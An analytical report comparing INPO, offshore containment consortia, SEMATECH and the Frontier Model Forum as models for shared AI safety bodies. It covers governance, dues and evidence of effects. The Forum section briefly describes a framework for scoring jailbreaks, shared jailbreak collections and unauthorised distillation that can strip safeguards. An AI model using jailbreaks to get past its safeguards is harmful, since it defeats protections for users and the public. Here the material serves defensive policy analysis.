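American nuclear plants have improved a great deal since INPO's founding. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) noted that reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island and more than 90 per cent in the three years before the article. Emergency shutdowns also became rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but regulators, insurers and the utilities' growing experience also influenced the plants over the same period.

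Utilities also had a commercial reason to follow INPO's advice. In *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026), Place says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. An AI safety body may find its members harder to persuade if its advice mostly delays their products.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has argued that INPO did not inspect some plants rigorously enough, and has questioned whether a body funded by the firms it inspects can be impartial.

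### Whether the oil industry could copy INPO

The Oil Spill Commission wanted the oil industry to found a safety institute on INPO's principles. Oil companies could easily afford one, and Macondo had shown that one firm's accident could hurt all of them. The government controls access to the seabed, so it could make membership a condition of drilling there. Such an institute could also hire experts whom the government could not.

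But the commission doubted that the oil industry could copy INPO in full. Nuclear utilities ran a small number of designs at fixed sites, while drilling rigs move and use many different technologies. The offshore industry also included many more kinds of company. Michael Bromwich, who headed the offshore regulator, warned that firms might refuse inspections that could reveal their secrets to competitors. Oil executives would want assurances that their cooperation could not later expose them to antitrust claims. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* agreed, and added that antitrust law is less of a problem for regulated utilities.

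The argument about fragmentation is weaker than it looks. The commission itself noted that each nuclear utility reportedly behaved like an "island unto itself" before Three Mile Island, and that the industry became cohesive only after the accident. The concerns about secrecy and antitrust are harder to answer, and also apply to AI developers. The leading developers are few, as the nuclear utilities were, but they compete directly and guard their designs, as oil companies do.

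The commission firmly held that the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, should not run the new body. API lobbied for the industry in Washington and also wrote many of its safety standards. Industry officials told the commission that API's standards were increasingly ones that almost every operator could already meet. The Interior Department had adopted many of these standards as regulations, so federal law had the same weaknesses. API had also spent years opposing a rule that would have required every operator to have a full safety management system. According to Safety+Health's *Blame to go around*, API was nevertheless developing its own safety programme for deepwater operations.

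The commission also rejected the idea that an industry body could replace a regulator. It pointed to a voluntary programme from 2004 in which the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks. The agency's chairman ended the programme in 2008 and called it "fundamentally flawed". The commission also cited electric utilities, which had followed a voluntary plan for storing toxic coal ash in place of federal rules. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of the ash. The dam belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority, which also operated nuclear plants and was a member of INPO. The Authority was therefore supervised much more closely in running its nuclear plants than in storing coal ash.

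### Legal form, regulators and insurers

MWCC's legal form determined who owned the equipment, how the owners voted and what firms that joined later paid. The permit requirement is a much better explanation than the legal form for why firms were willing to pay, since HWCG's members met the same regulation mainly by sharing and hiring equipment.

The answer is less clear for INPO. Claims Journal argued that INPO worked because chief executives took part and the reviews were private and highly critical, not because of federal authority or penalties. Both features depend on INPO being a private body. A government inspectorate would find it harder to keep its grades secret and could not draw its directors from the firms it inspects.

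But a jointly owned company could have the same kind of board and keep the same secrets, so nonprofit status was probably not essential. The Oil Spill Commission cited similar findings about Responsible Care, a safety programme that chemical companies run through their trade associations. The American association can expel a firm that breaks the programme's rules, but executives achieved more by pressuring one another at meetings.

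Regulators and insurers gave INPO's private reviews more force, and reactor startups offer a rough test of how much that backing matters. Every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO, but many startups have held back. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's programme for suppliers. Most of these firms have no commercial plant to insure yet. An adviser to one of them, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit without knowing how the NRC would oversee very small reactors. INPO is still a nonprofit, as it was when the utilities joined, so its legal form cannot explain why they joined and many startups have not. The test is imperfect because INPO developed its methods for large conventional reactors, and they may not suit the startups' designs.

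The NRC now plans to inspect plants less often, and its chair, Ho Nieh, has justified this partly by citing the strength of the industry's own safety culture. If utilities listen to INPO partly because the NRC backs it, fewer federal inspections could weaken INPO too.

Neither body is mainly a research laboratory, which is the main limit of the comparison. MWCC supplies equipment and INPO inspects plants, and outsiders can check both kinds of work fairly easily. Federal rules require operators to have capping stacks tested every quarter, and an insurer can base a premium on INPO's grade. Requiring a research result by a certain date is much harder. American AI developers need no permit to release a model, but if the government introduced one, it could make them pay for a shared testing service, much as it made oil companies pay for containment equipment. A rule making them pay for open-ended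 research would be much harder to write.

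## SEMATECH, a nonprofit funded by chipmakers and the Pentagon

In the 1980s, the federal government offered to pay half the cost of joint research if American chipmakers paid the other half. Fourteen firms voluntarily agreed, and for about eight years the Department of Defense helped fund their laboratory, SEMATECH (short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology"). It was based in Austin, Texas, as was MCC. Other industries soon cited SEMATECH as a model for partnership with government, although the evidence for its success is weaker than its reputation suggests.

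### Why the chipmakers chose a nonprofit

American firms led the world in chips until the early 1980s, when Japanese firms took much of their market. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said at a symposium recorded in the National Research Council's *The U.S. Experience* (2003) that American firms were good at developing new chips but poor at manufacturing them. They lost 10 to 20 per cent of their silicon wafers, the discs that each hold hundreds of chips, during production, while Japanese firms lost 2 per cent. Japanese plants also produced two to three times as many wafers in the same time with the same equipment. In 1987 a panel of Pentagon advisers warned that the American industry's decline could threaten national security.

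Tech Monitor reported that the industry's trade association originally wanted 20 to 30 members, who would together pay $125 million a year if the government matched it. The firms incorporated SEMATECH in Delaware in August 1987. It began with fourteen members, including IBM, Intel, Texas Instruments and AT&T. Three other members, Motorola, Digital Equipment and Advanced Micro Devices, had also helped found MCC.

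SEMATECH was a nonprofit, and its members do not seem to have wanted income from it. They would benefit from a better production line through sales of their own chips. MCC's share model would also have been awkward with public funding, because Congress was unlikely to fund research whose profits went to IBM and Intel as dividends.

SEMATECH's charter barred it from making chips for commercial sale, according to *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, a paper by the think tank CSIS. This was probably because a laboratory that sold chips would have competed, with a federal subsidy, against the firms that funded it. It might also have lost its antitrust protection, because the NCRPA did not yet cover joint production.

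The ban on selling chips probably limited SEMATECH's ability to improve manufacturing. Moore recalled that it could do little without running a factory at full volume. A body that cannot sell its chips has no obvious way to pay for such a factory.

### What the members and the government paid

Each member owed 1 per cent of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million, according to Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996). The charge was based on the previous year's sales. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, adds in *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989) that a member that made electronic equipment could instead be charged on the chips it bought.

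The floor and the ceiling made a large difference, as two invented members show:

| | Small member | Large member |
|---|---|---|
| Semiconductor sales in the previous year | $50 million | $3 billion |
| 1 per cent of sales | $500,000 | $30 million |
| Dues after the floor or ceiling | $1 million | $15 million |
| Dues as a share of sales | 2 per cent | 0.5 per cent |
| Government money that the dues could attract | $1 million | $15 million |

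The large firm sells 60 times as much as the small one but pays only 15 times as much. Firms with sales below $100 million paid more than 1 per cent of sales, and those with sales above $1.5 billion paid less. Executives at smaller chipmakers such as Cypress Semiconductor said they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more. They also had reason to doubt that joining would give them much say over the research.

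Members promised to pay in full for the first four years and had to give two years' notice before leaving. This was a much firmer commitment than MCC's shareholders had made.

Congress provided $100 million for each of fiscal years 1988 and 1989 through the Defense Department's budget. Federal, state and local government money together could not exceed half of SEMATECH's research costs. Before each federal payment, an outside accountant had to certify how much the members had contributed. By late July 1989, the members had paid about $143 million and the Pentagon about $142 million. Texas had provided land and buildings through its state university, and the members also planned to match their value.

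The matching rule made departures more expensive for the remaining members. If a member that paid $10 million left and nobody made up the difference, SEMATECH could lose $10 million of government money as well.

Moore put the total federal contribution at about $850 million. At the same symposium, an official asked whether SEMATECH would have formed without the government. Clark McFadden, the lawyer who introduced the panel, thought it unlikely. In his view, federal involvement made the project seem urgent, and most of the companies felt they could not risk being left out.

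### What the Pentagon could decide

Each of the fourteen member firms had a representative on SEMATECH's board, which set general policy and chose the chief executive. An association of American suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials also had a seat. The Pentagon paid about as much as all fourteen firms together, but its representative, the programme manager from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), had no vote.

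Congress wanted the government to have an important voice but also wanted SEMATECH to run its own affairs, so it deliberately limited the Pentagon's power to change the research programme. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Understanding* with SEMATECH, signed in May 1988, put this arrangement into effect. It required SEMATECH to write an operating plan each year "in consultation with" the Secretary of Defense and a new advisory council, but set no technical targets. The money came as grants, and the memorandum stated that it was not a contract under procurement law, so the Pentagon could not hold SEMATECH to a fixed list of deliverables.

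In return, the Pentagon could use SEMATECH's inventions and trade secrets on the same terms as a member. It could pass them to its contractors for military work but not for commercial use. SEMATECH had to hire an independent auditor to check how it spent federal money, and GAO and the Pentagon's inspector general could examine its records.

DARPA had more influence than these terms suggest. Before it signed the memorandum, it complained that SEMATECH's first plan lacked clear tasks and milestones, and that too little of the research would take place outside SEMATECH. SEMATECH agreed to improve its plans, and its board allowed 20 per cent of the budget to go to outside projects. GAO described DARPA as approving the operating plans, although the memorandum required only consultation. The difference may not have mattered much, since SEMATECH needed new federal money every year and so had good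 reason to keep DARPA satisfied.

SEMATECH's chief administrative officer told GAO that DARPA had improved its planning and had never tried to micromanage SEMATECH or push it towards military research. He was unlikely to criticise his largest funder to a government auditor, but officials at the Commerce Department and the National Science Foundation also supported DARPA's role. They said DARPA was more involved in commercial research than the Office of the Secretary of Defense and would be more willing to let SEMATECH pursue commercial goals.

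The advisory council worked much less well. Congress created it in December 1987 to give SEMATECH and the Pentagon advice from a wider group. Five of its twelve members were federal officials, and the president was to appoint the other seven, mostly from industry. Almost two years later, the council had never met. The Secretary of Defense had not sent the president any names, so it could not reach a quorum. Defense officials said they had worried that the council would duplicate another new committee on semiconductors. By the time of GAO's report, they had settled on candidates, but one had not returned the paperwork.

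The Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH (1989) nevertheless issued its first annual report that May. A Commerce Department official had prepared the report, which recommended another $100 million. GAO urged the Secretary to send the names, and the Pentagon agreed. SEMATECH said it did not oppose the council but complained that its managers lost time explaining their work to each new group.

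A shared AI safety body that relied on political appointments for outside oversight could go without it for just as long. SEMATECH at least had GAO, which Congress had asked to assess the consortium every year while it received federal funding.

### Engineers on loan

SEMATECH borrowed staff from its members, as MCC had planned to do, but with much more success. It aimed to fill half of its technical workforce with people from member companies, usually for two years at a time. By September 1989, 181 borrowed employees filled 51 per cent of the posts in its operating divisions. Each member had between 3 and 27 people in the laboratory, roughly in line with the dues it paid, whatever the formal arrangements on the board.

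SEMATECH's rules made lending staff less risky for its members. It reimbursed members for the salaries of the people they lent. It also promised not to hire those people permanently without the member's consent, because it feared that firms would otherwise keep their best people at home. One company screened seven applicants for each one it sent to be interviewed. GAO checked 20 randomly chosen personnel files and found that SEMATECH's interviewers had given ten of the applicants at least one "outstanding" rating. Six had received nothing better than "acceptable", and four files contained no evaluation.

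SEMATECH had asked another semiconductor consortium what it had learned from borrowing staff. GAO did not name the consortium, but MCC seems a likely candidate.

SEMATECH did fairly well on the first test of whether members would use its work. It built a chip factory in 32 weeks, when a similar one typically took two years. MCC had mostly sent out reports that nobody read, but in November 1988 SEMATECH gave every member the factory plans and held a three-day workshop, which more than 200 people attended. According to SEMATECH, six members intended to copy the design when they built or upgraded their own factories.

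Some engineers on loan to SEMATECH brought pet projects from their own companies, and few had experience of managing budgets. According to CSIS, SEMATECH set up an investment council with open rules for awarding contracts, partly to stop managers competing to control the money.

SEMATECH also let rivals compare sensitive data. Members submitted about 50 measures of their factories' performance, and each could recognise its own figures in the results but not anyone else's. One company discovered it was paying more for electricity than any other member and negotiated a lower price. AI developers could compare rates of safety incidents in the same way, although with only five firms it would be easier to guess whose figures were whose.

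### The change of programme and the firms that left

SEMATECH originally planned to develop complete manufacturing processes in three phases, narrowing the lines etched on a chip from 0.8 microns (millionths of a metre) to 0.5 and then 0.35 so that more components would fit. To save time, it began with two chips that members already knew how to make, a memory chip from IBM and another type from AT&T.

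This went badly, partly because the members wanted different things. Moore recalled that some expected to receive the next generation of technology, while others expected joint research on manufacturing. AT&T also regarded its process as proprietary, so SEMATECH made AT&T's chip successfully but could not tell the other members how. They therefore had little to gain from further improvements to the chip. A shared AI safety laboratory could have the same problem if a developer let it test a model but would not let it explain the results to competitors.

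In 1989 SEMATECH cut back the first phase and postponed its target for the narrowest lines from the end of 1992 to mid-1993. It also began to spend much more on American makers of chipmaking machines. Most of these companies were small, and chipmakers feared having to depend on Japanese suppliers. Projects with equipment makers received less than $30 million in 1989 but about $130 million of a $233 million budget in 1991.

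The new work was practical and mostly short-term. According to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, about 80 per cent of SEMATECH's research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years. DARPA had some concerns about the move away from longer-term research but did not stop it. CSIS argued that a contract with fixed targets would very likely have broken up the consortium. This is plausible, because the programme moved far from its original plan.

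SEMATECH spent some of its money poorly. It put $75 million into GCA, an American maker of the machines that project circuit patterns onto wafers, and the company closed anyway.

Helping suppliers also made it harder to keep the benefits for members. At first, a supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Suppliers and non-members objected strongly, and SEMATECH dropped the rule in late 1991. Members could still get new machines six to nine months before anyone else. SEMATECH also dropped a rule that had given members exclusive use of its knowledge for two years.

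LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, around the time the first four-year commitments ran out. Harris followed a year later. Irwin and Klenow reported that all three complained about the change of programme, because they had joined to develop better ways of making chips and SEMATECH was now giving cash to equipment companies. According to press reports in 1994, AT&T's chip business also gave notice that it might leave.

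SEMATECH's board of competitors could change the research plan without asking the government. This flexibility helped SEMATECH survive, but it also led three members to leave, because a firm that disliked the new plan had little reason to stay once its commitment expired.

### After the federal money ended

Congress originally expected to fund SEMATECH for five years but later extended the support. In mid-1994 SEMATECH announced that it would stop relying on the Pentagon's money, which ended in the 1996 fiscal year. Moore said that the industry had decided it was no longer appropriate to ask for the money, and that this surprised people in Washington. But Irwin and Klenow cited reports of an unwritten understanding from 1987 that the funding would end after ten years if SEMATECH succeeded, so the decision may have been less voluntary than it sounded. A later amendment suspended most of the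 original terms of the U.S. Department of Defense memorandum but still allowed DARPA to observe board meetings.

*SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) reports that the remaining members later paid more than they did when the government was matching their dues. This is probably the best evidence that they found SEMATECH useful, since nothing obliged them to stay indefinitely.

SEMATECH also began to admit foreign firms, which it had once excluded. In 1988 it had turned away a Japanese applicant. Flamm and Wang identify the applicant as NEC, but Irwin and Klenow say it was Hitachi's American subsidiary. In 1995 SEMATECH decided to work with foreign companies on equipment for larger, 300-millimetre wafers. Suppliers could not afford to develop new machines for two wafer sizes at once, so chipmakers around the world had to change size together. Philips, STMicroelectronics, Infineon, Hyundai,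 LG Semicon and TSMC joined.

*Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors* records that SEMATECH announced a subsidiary called International SEMATECH in April 1998 and merged with it in January 2000. The combined body soon had thirteen members, eight American and five foreign. Moore was disappointed that essentially no new American chipmakers had joined since the founding, even though many more existed by then.

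SEMATECH later moved from Austin to Albany, New York. When it turned 25 in 2012, its members and partners made about half of the world's chips, according to gasworld's *SEMATECH Celebrates 25 Years*. In 2015 the state university's nanotechnology institution in Albany absorbed it, ending its 28 years as an independent body.

### What two studies found

American chipmakers recovered much of their market share while SEMATECH was operating, but the dollar also fell, the United States signed a semiconductor trade agreement with Japan, and the market moved from memory chips towards microprocessors, where American firms were stronger. Two studies from the 1990s tried to measure SEMATECH's own effects.

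Irwin and Klenow asked whether SEMATECH raised or lowered its members' research spending. Their total spending should have risen if SEMATECH committed them to useful work that each would rather have left to the others, and fallen if it let them share work that each would otherwise have done alone. Suppose fourteen firms would each have spent $1 million testing the same machine. If SEMATECH tests it once for $1 million and the government pays half, the firms spend a total of $500,000 instead of $14 million, and all learn the same thing.

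The study used the accounts of 71 American semiconductor firms from 1970 to 1993. The sample included only six of SEMATECH's fourteen members, because firms such as IBM mainly sold other products. Irwin and Klenow compared research spending as a share of sales at members and non-members, allowing for each firm's usual level, its spending the year before, its age and conditions in the industry that year. Membership appeared to reduce the share by 1 to 1.8 percentage points, and Irwin and Klenow took 1.4 points as typical. The members in the sample had sales of $20.7 billion in 1991, so this implied that they spent about $300 million a year less on research than they would have without SEMATECH.

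Irwin and Klenow concluded that SEMATECH mainly helped its members avoid duplicating research. They thought this weakened the case for a subsidy, because firms that save money by sharing research should be willing to pay for it themselves. They also surveyed all fourteen current and former members, but only five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had let them spend less.

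Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and found serious errors. The headings on two sets of results had been swapped, and one reported fall of 1.04 percentage points should have been about 0.01. Twelve of the 71 firms were not directly involved in producing semiconductors. When larger firms were given more weight, membership still appeared to reduce spending by about 1.5 points. But the results varied with the method and the choice of firms, and most became very uncertain once Flamm and Wang added data up to 1998. They concluded, with reservations, that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' spending somewhat.

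Flamm and Wang also rejected the argument about subsidies. Sharing early research can make later projects worthwhile that no firm would have started alone. Suppose two firms each need $30 million of preliminary research before they can spend $20 million on a product that will bring in $45 million. Alone, each would lose $5 million, so neither begins. If they split the preliminary work, each spends $35 million and makes a $10 million profit. Sharing has increased total research, and researchers who look only for savings could misread what happened. Flamm and Wang added that the public may gain more from research than the firms doing it can earn, even when none of their knowledge leaks to competitors.

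The second study, *Estimating the Benefits from Collaboration* (Link, Teece and Finan, 1996), calculated members' rate of return on a sample of SEMATECH projects that had finished by April 1993. It relied on member companies' estimates of what each project had been worth to them. The members had never tracked these benefits systematically, so their answers were partly guesses. Where a company would not give a figure, the study counted the benefit as zero, which probably made the estimated return too low. It did not try to measure benefits to the public or to firms outside SEMATECH.

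SEMATECH's own claims were much bolder. In about 2006, one of its strategists told a conference that members were earning a 540 per cent annual return, according to Silicon Semiconductor's *SEMATECH's collaborative model*. He was promoting SEMATECH's methods to other industries, so the figure deserves little weight without an independent check.

Neither study can separate the effect of being a nonprofit from the effects of SEMATECH's other features. Irwin and Klenow compared members with non-members, but every member belonged to the same nonprofit, paid under the same rules and benefited from the same subsidy. Link, Teece and Finan had no comparison group. A member such as Intel would have gained as much from a better machine if a jointly owned company had developed it.

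MCC is the closest available comparison, since it was in the same city and shared several members with SEMATECH. But they also differed in subject, funding and staffing. SEMATECH's members had a narrower problem, had to give two years' notice before leaving, and lent engineers who could bring the results back to their employers. These differences probably did more to keep SEMATECH going than its lack of shares, and a jointly owned company could have adopted the same rules on notice and staff.

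## The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association

The Frontier Model Forum is structured like SEMATECH. Competitors formed a nonprofit corporation, fund it through dues and each have a seat on its board. But the Forum is much smaller and has no laboratory. It tries to identify good safety practice for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), supports research and gives developers a way to warn one another about dangers. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced it in July 2023, registered it in Delaware and chose the 501(c)(6) status of an industry association. Chris Meserole, who had run an AI programme at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, became its first executive director that October, as the technology news site The Decoder reported.

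### Six members, six directors

Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page, and the membership seems to have stayed the same since. Longterm Wiki's *Frontier Model Forum* entry records a March 2026 copy of the membership page that lists the same six members. They do not include xAI or any Chinese developer. When the Forum later released a method for rating attacks on AI models, executives from every member except Meta publicly endorsed it, but this is weak evidence that Meta has left.

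The Forum's first Form 990, the annual return that tax-exempt organisations file with the IRS, covers July 2023 to June 2024. According to the copy on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax data, the Forum has one class of voting members, and each voting member appoints one director. The board can make every decision without the members' separate approval.

The return lists four of the five directors at the time as "independent", a narrow tax term that mostly concerns whether a director takes pay from the organisation or does business with it. A Microsoft executive appointed by Microsoft can therefore count as independent. The fifth director was apparently Meserole, a Forum employee.

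The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six directors, one from each member firm. At least four work in policy or public affairs, and none is a chief executive. At INPO, the nuclear industry's safety body, most directors are chief executives, who can order changes at their own plants. The Forum's directors probably have to persuade someone else at their firms to order such changes.

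The website outlines this arrangement but does not include the bylaws, so outsiders cannot tell what majority the board needs, whether one firm can block a decision, or what happens if six directors split evenly.

### What a firm must promise

To join the Frontier Model Forum, a firm must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. The Forum defines a frontier model as one that outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. If the best model in wide use a year ago scored 60 on a set of tests and the best today scores 80, a firm whose new model scores 65 could qualify. The Forum says it chose a broad definition so that more firms could contribute.

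The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page adds several safety conditions. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, and publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. It must support outside evaluations and independent research. It must also review safety throughout a model's life, through a process that can delay or suspend a release.

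These conditions are stricter than those of most trade associations, but a firm can meet them without ever having delayed anything. They apply to admission, and the Forum has not said publicly whether it rechecks members later or could expel one that stopped reviewing its models.

Members must also take part in the Forum's work and support it financially for at least three years. If the period starts when a firm joins, Amazon's and Meta's commitments run until about May 2027. The founders' commitments would have ended in mid-2026, but the rule may never have applied to them, since the Forum wrote its criteria for new members during its first year. SEMATECH's members promised to pay dues for four years and give two years' notice before leaving, while the Forum has published no notice period.

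### Dues of roughly $500,000 a firm

The first tax return gives a fairly detailed account of the Forum's money:

| July 2023 to June 2024 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Members' dues | $2,000,000 |
| Total spending | $1,026,420 |
| of which pay and benefits | $401,888 |
| of which legal fees | $202,278 |
| of which advertising | $165,105 |
| Grants | $0 |
| Net assets at the end of the year | $974,676 |

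The Forum has not published its fee scale, but its finances over two years fit a guess of $500,000 per member each year. If the four founders paid equal amounts, and Amazon and Meta had not yet paid anything, each founder owed $500,000. Siviq also lists exactly $500,000 still owed to the Forum at the end of June 2024, which looks like one member's dues. The Forum reported revenue of $3 million the following year, which would be $500,000 from each of six members.

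A flat fee would cost Anthropic as much as Google, whereas SEMATECH based its fees on members' sales and collected up to $15 million a year from the largest. For any Forum member, $500,000 is a small sum. This makes the Forum easy to sustain, but it also means a member loses very little by ignoring it.

The Forum's only employee in 2023 was Meserole, and it hired its next in March 2024. Programmes accounted for 55 per cent of its spending in the first year and 61 per cent in the second, while administration fell from 42 to 35 per cent. With $3 million a year, the Forum could not do what INPO did in 2010 with $99 million and about 400 staff. It could not inspect its members' models in any depth, even if its bylaws allowed it.

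In the year of that first return, the Forum also had no whistleblower policy, and no independent accountant audited its financial statements. New organisations often lack these ordinary safeguards, and the Forum may have added them since.

### Briefs, reports and a rating method

The Forum's annual report lists four workstreams, on biology, cyber risks, the security of AI systems, and "frontier AI frameworks", the documents in which developers explain how they will test for and respond to severe risks. By 2026 the Forum's *Updates* page also listed a workstream on nuclear risks.

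The biology workstream meets every two months and includes outside experts as well as staff from the member firms. These meetings inform short issue briefs. A March 2025 brief sorted the results of biological safety tests into those that developers should publish, those that only trusted experts should see, and those that should stay private. Another described an emerging consensus on how capable a model must be in biology before it needs further testing or stronger safeguards. By the end of July 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five longer technical reports, a lot for its small staff.

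Its rating method is more practical. A jailbreak is a repeatable technique for getting past a model's safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* describes how assessors score one on four points:

- how much capability it adds;
- how wide a range of capabilities it unlocks;
- how easily an attacker can use it;
- how easily someone could discover it.

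A jailbreak that takes an expert a week and produces textbook advice should score low, while one that any user could copy from a web page and that produces working attack code should score high. A developer would then know to fix the second one first. The Forum still has to find out whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores, and it is taking public comments until 21 December 2026.

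The announcement does not require members to fix a jailbreak that scores high, and the Forum's other publications are also guidance. Its published work does not include testing a member's unreleased model, the task for which developers most need a neutral body.

### Sharing warnings between rivals

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's members signed an agreement to share information about risks specific to frontier AI. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three categories of such information. Vulnerabilities are flaws such as jailbreaks or corrupted training data. Threats are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. "Capabilities of concern" are things a model can do that might cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop a biological weapon.

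The agreement is voluntary. A year later the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols through a confidential system that also protects intellectual property and keeps the firms within antitrust law. The Forum has used the arrangement to write guidance on prompts that could serve harmless or dangerous purposes in biology and cybersecurity. But it did not report how many warnings members sent, which firms sent them, or how often a warning led someone to change a model.

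No individual warning has become public. The closest case concerns *adversarial distillation*, in which a firm trains a model on large numbers of answers from a competitor's model without permission. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that the Chinese developer DeepSeek was still doing this to American models. The Forum published an issue brief on the subject the same month. The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying* reports that Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese firms, Moonshot and MiniMax, of the practice.

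In April, the Hindustan Times published *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report that the three firms were sharing information through the Forum to help them detect such copying attempts. OpenAI confirmed it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The public record does not show what data the firms exchanged, who sent the first warning, or whether anyone blocked an account as a result.

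The case shows that fierce rivals will use the Forum when they have a common opponent. They also had a strong commercial motive. According to the same report, American officials estimated that unauthorised distillation costs the country's AI firms billions of dollars a year in profit. The firms also have a safety argument, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But a developer gives away little by reporting an outsider's attack, while reporting a dangerous fault in its own model gives competitors something they could use against it. MCC's members kept their technical problems from one another for that reason. The distillation case is therefore weak evidence of whether AI developers will admit their own failures.

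In a May 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguished this kind of sharing from incident reporting, which it described as typically going one way, from a company to an authority, within a set time after something has gone wrong. The Forum is not such an authority, and its members have no published duty to tell it about an accident.

The Forum was founded with a mandate to set up channels among companies, governments and others, but so far the agreement covers only member firms. The Forum plans to try voluntary sharing with other frontier AI companies first, and to open further channels to governments "as needed".

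### The AI Safety Fund and one of its grants

The AI Safety Fund, at $12 million, is much larger than the Forum's own budget. The four founding members and several philanthropic donors set it up in late 2023. The donors were Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, the McGovern Foundation and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Forum has not published how much each gave.

At first a separate nonprofit, the Meridian Institute, managed the fund, which probably explains why the Forum's first tax return shows no grants. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing down, and the Forum took over the fund. According to the Forum, the first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and the second, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11. The average per recipient rose from about $330,000 to about $470,000. The remaining money will go to narrow projects on urgent problems.

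One first-round priority was testing whether AI models could help someone misuse biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, received a grant and built the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about solving practical problems in virus research. Experts checked the questions, which include original photographs and micrographs because many laboratory problems are visible only under a microscope. Developers can use the test to see how useful a new model's advice would be to someone working with viruses.

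Developers and donors paid into the fund, the fund gave SecureBio a grant, and the developers got a test they could use on their own models. SecureBio also made the questions available to regulators and academic researchers, who had paid nothing. MCC would have given the results only to the firms that funded them. The annual report does not state the size of the grant, who selected it, or whether any member held back a model because of the test.

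Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts to test whether models could help with bacterial weapons. It had not released them when the report came out, because reviewers were still checking whether the prompts themselves could be dangerous.

The change of manager gave the members more influence over the fund. Meridian, a separate organisation, had separated the developers from the researchers who study their products. Now the Forum, whose board consists of developers, manages the money, including the philanthropic donors' contributions. The Forum could restore some of that separation by letting outside scientists choose the grants, and it may already do so informally.

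### The missing advisory board

When the founders launched the Frontier Model Forum, they said it would set up an advisory board "over the coming months", with members from varied backgrounds, to help guide its strategy and priorities. In 2024 the Forum was still promising a "global advisory board" that would include people from universities and civil society.

By September 2026 the Forum's website no longer mentioned an advisory board. Its governance section described only the executive director and the operating board of members' representatives. The annual report lists no advisers, and the Forum's news list doesn't announce the appointment of any. The Forum seems to have dropped the plan without explanation.

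SEMATECH's advisory council also failed to meet, but a federal auditor noticed and pressed the Pentagon to act. Nobody outside the Forum had a similar right to question it. The Forum consults outside experts in its workstreams and may have decided that this was enough. However, an expert who comments on a draft about virology has no say in whether the Forum should work on virology.

### Whether the members control their own watchdog

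The Union of Concerned Scientists doubted that INPO could be impartial about the firms that funded it. This objection applies even more strongly to the Forum's structure, because its members pay all its dues and appoint its board, and no insurer or regulator uses the Forum to put pressure on them.

In the Forum's defence, it was never meant to be a watchdog. Meserole (2026) told a House subcommittee that he had joined because he thought the public and policymakers would need "trusted and credible channels" for information from the industry about frontier AI. The Forum does not grade its members, so it cannot grade them too generously. Firms may also speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them, and they would be unlikely to send their jailbreaks to an organisation that might publish them.

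This reply is mostly right about what the Forum does, but it sets a standard that the Forum only partly meets. The Forum publishes its briefs, but warnings go only to other members. There may be good reasons for this. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI-Cyber Workstream* page explains that publications on cyber threats can themselves create security risks. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings each year without revealing their contents, which would give outsiders some evidence that the channel works.

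Voluntary guidance can also become federal regulation, as many of the American Petroleum Institute's undemanding standards did. The Forum has sent comments on AI standards and testing to federal agencies, and its briefs often describe what its members already do or are close to agreeing on. If a government took its definition of a dangerous biological capability from the Forum, the firms subject to the rule would have helped write it. Those firms may well know the subject best, which makes it more important that someone without a product to sell reviews their work.

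### What the tax status requires

Most of these limits come from the members' decisions:

| Feature of the Forum | Does 501(c)(6) status require it? |
|---|---|
| Members receive no share of a surplus | Yes |
| Donors cannot deduct gifts as charitable gifts | Yes |
| It does not test each member's models | Partly; such testing could not be its main work if it mostly served individual members |
| It does not lobby | No |
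| Its members' representatives make up the board | No |
| It has no advisory board | No |
| Members choose what to share | No |
| It does not publish its bylaws or fees | No |

The members adopted the ban on lobbying voluntarily, since an industry association may lobby without limit. The Forum still answers government requests for comment and testifies to Congress, which it evidently does not regard as lobbying. The ban avoids the conflict that worried the Oil Spill Commission in the case of the American Petroleum Institute, although each member can still lobby for itself.

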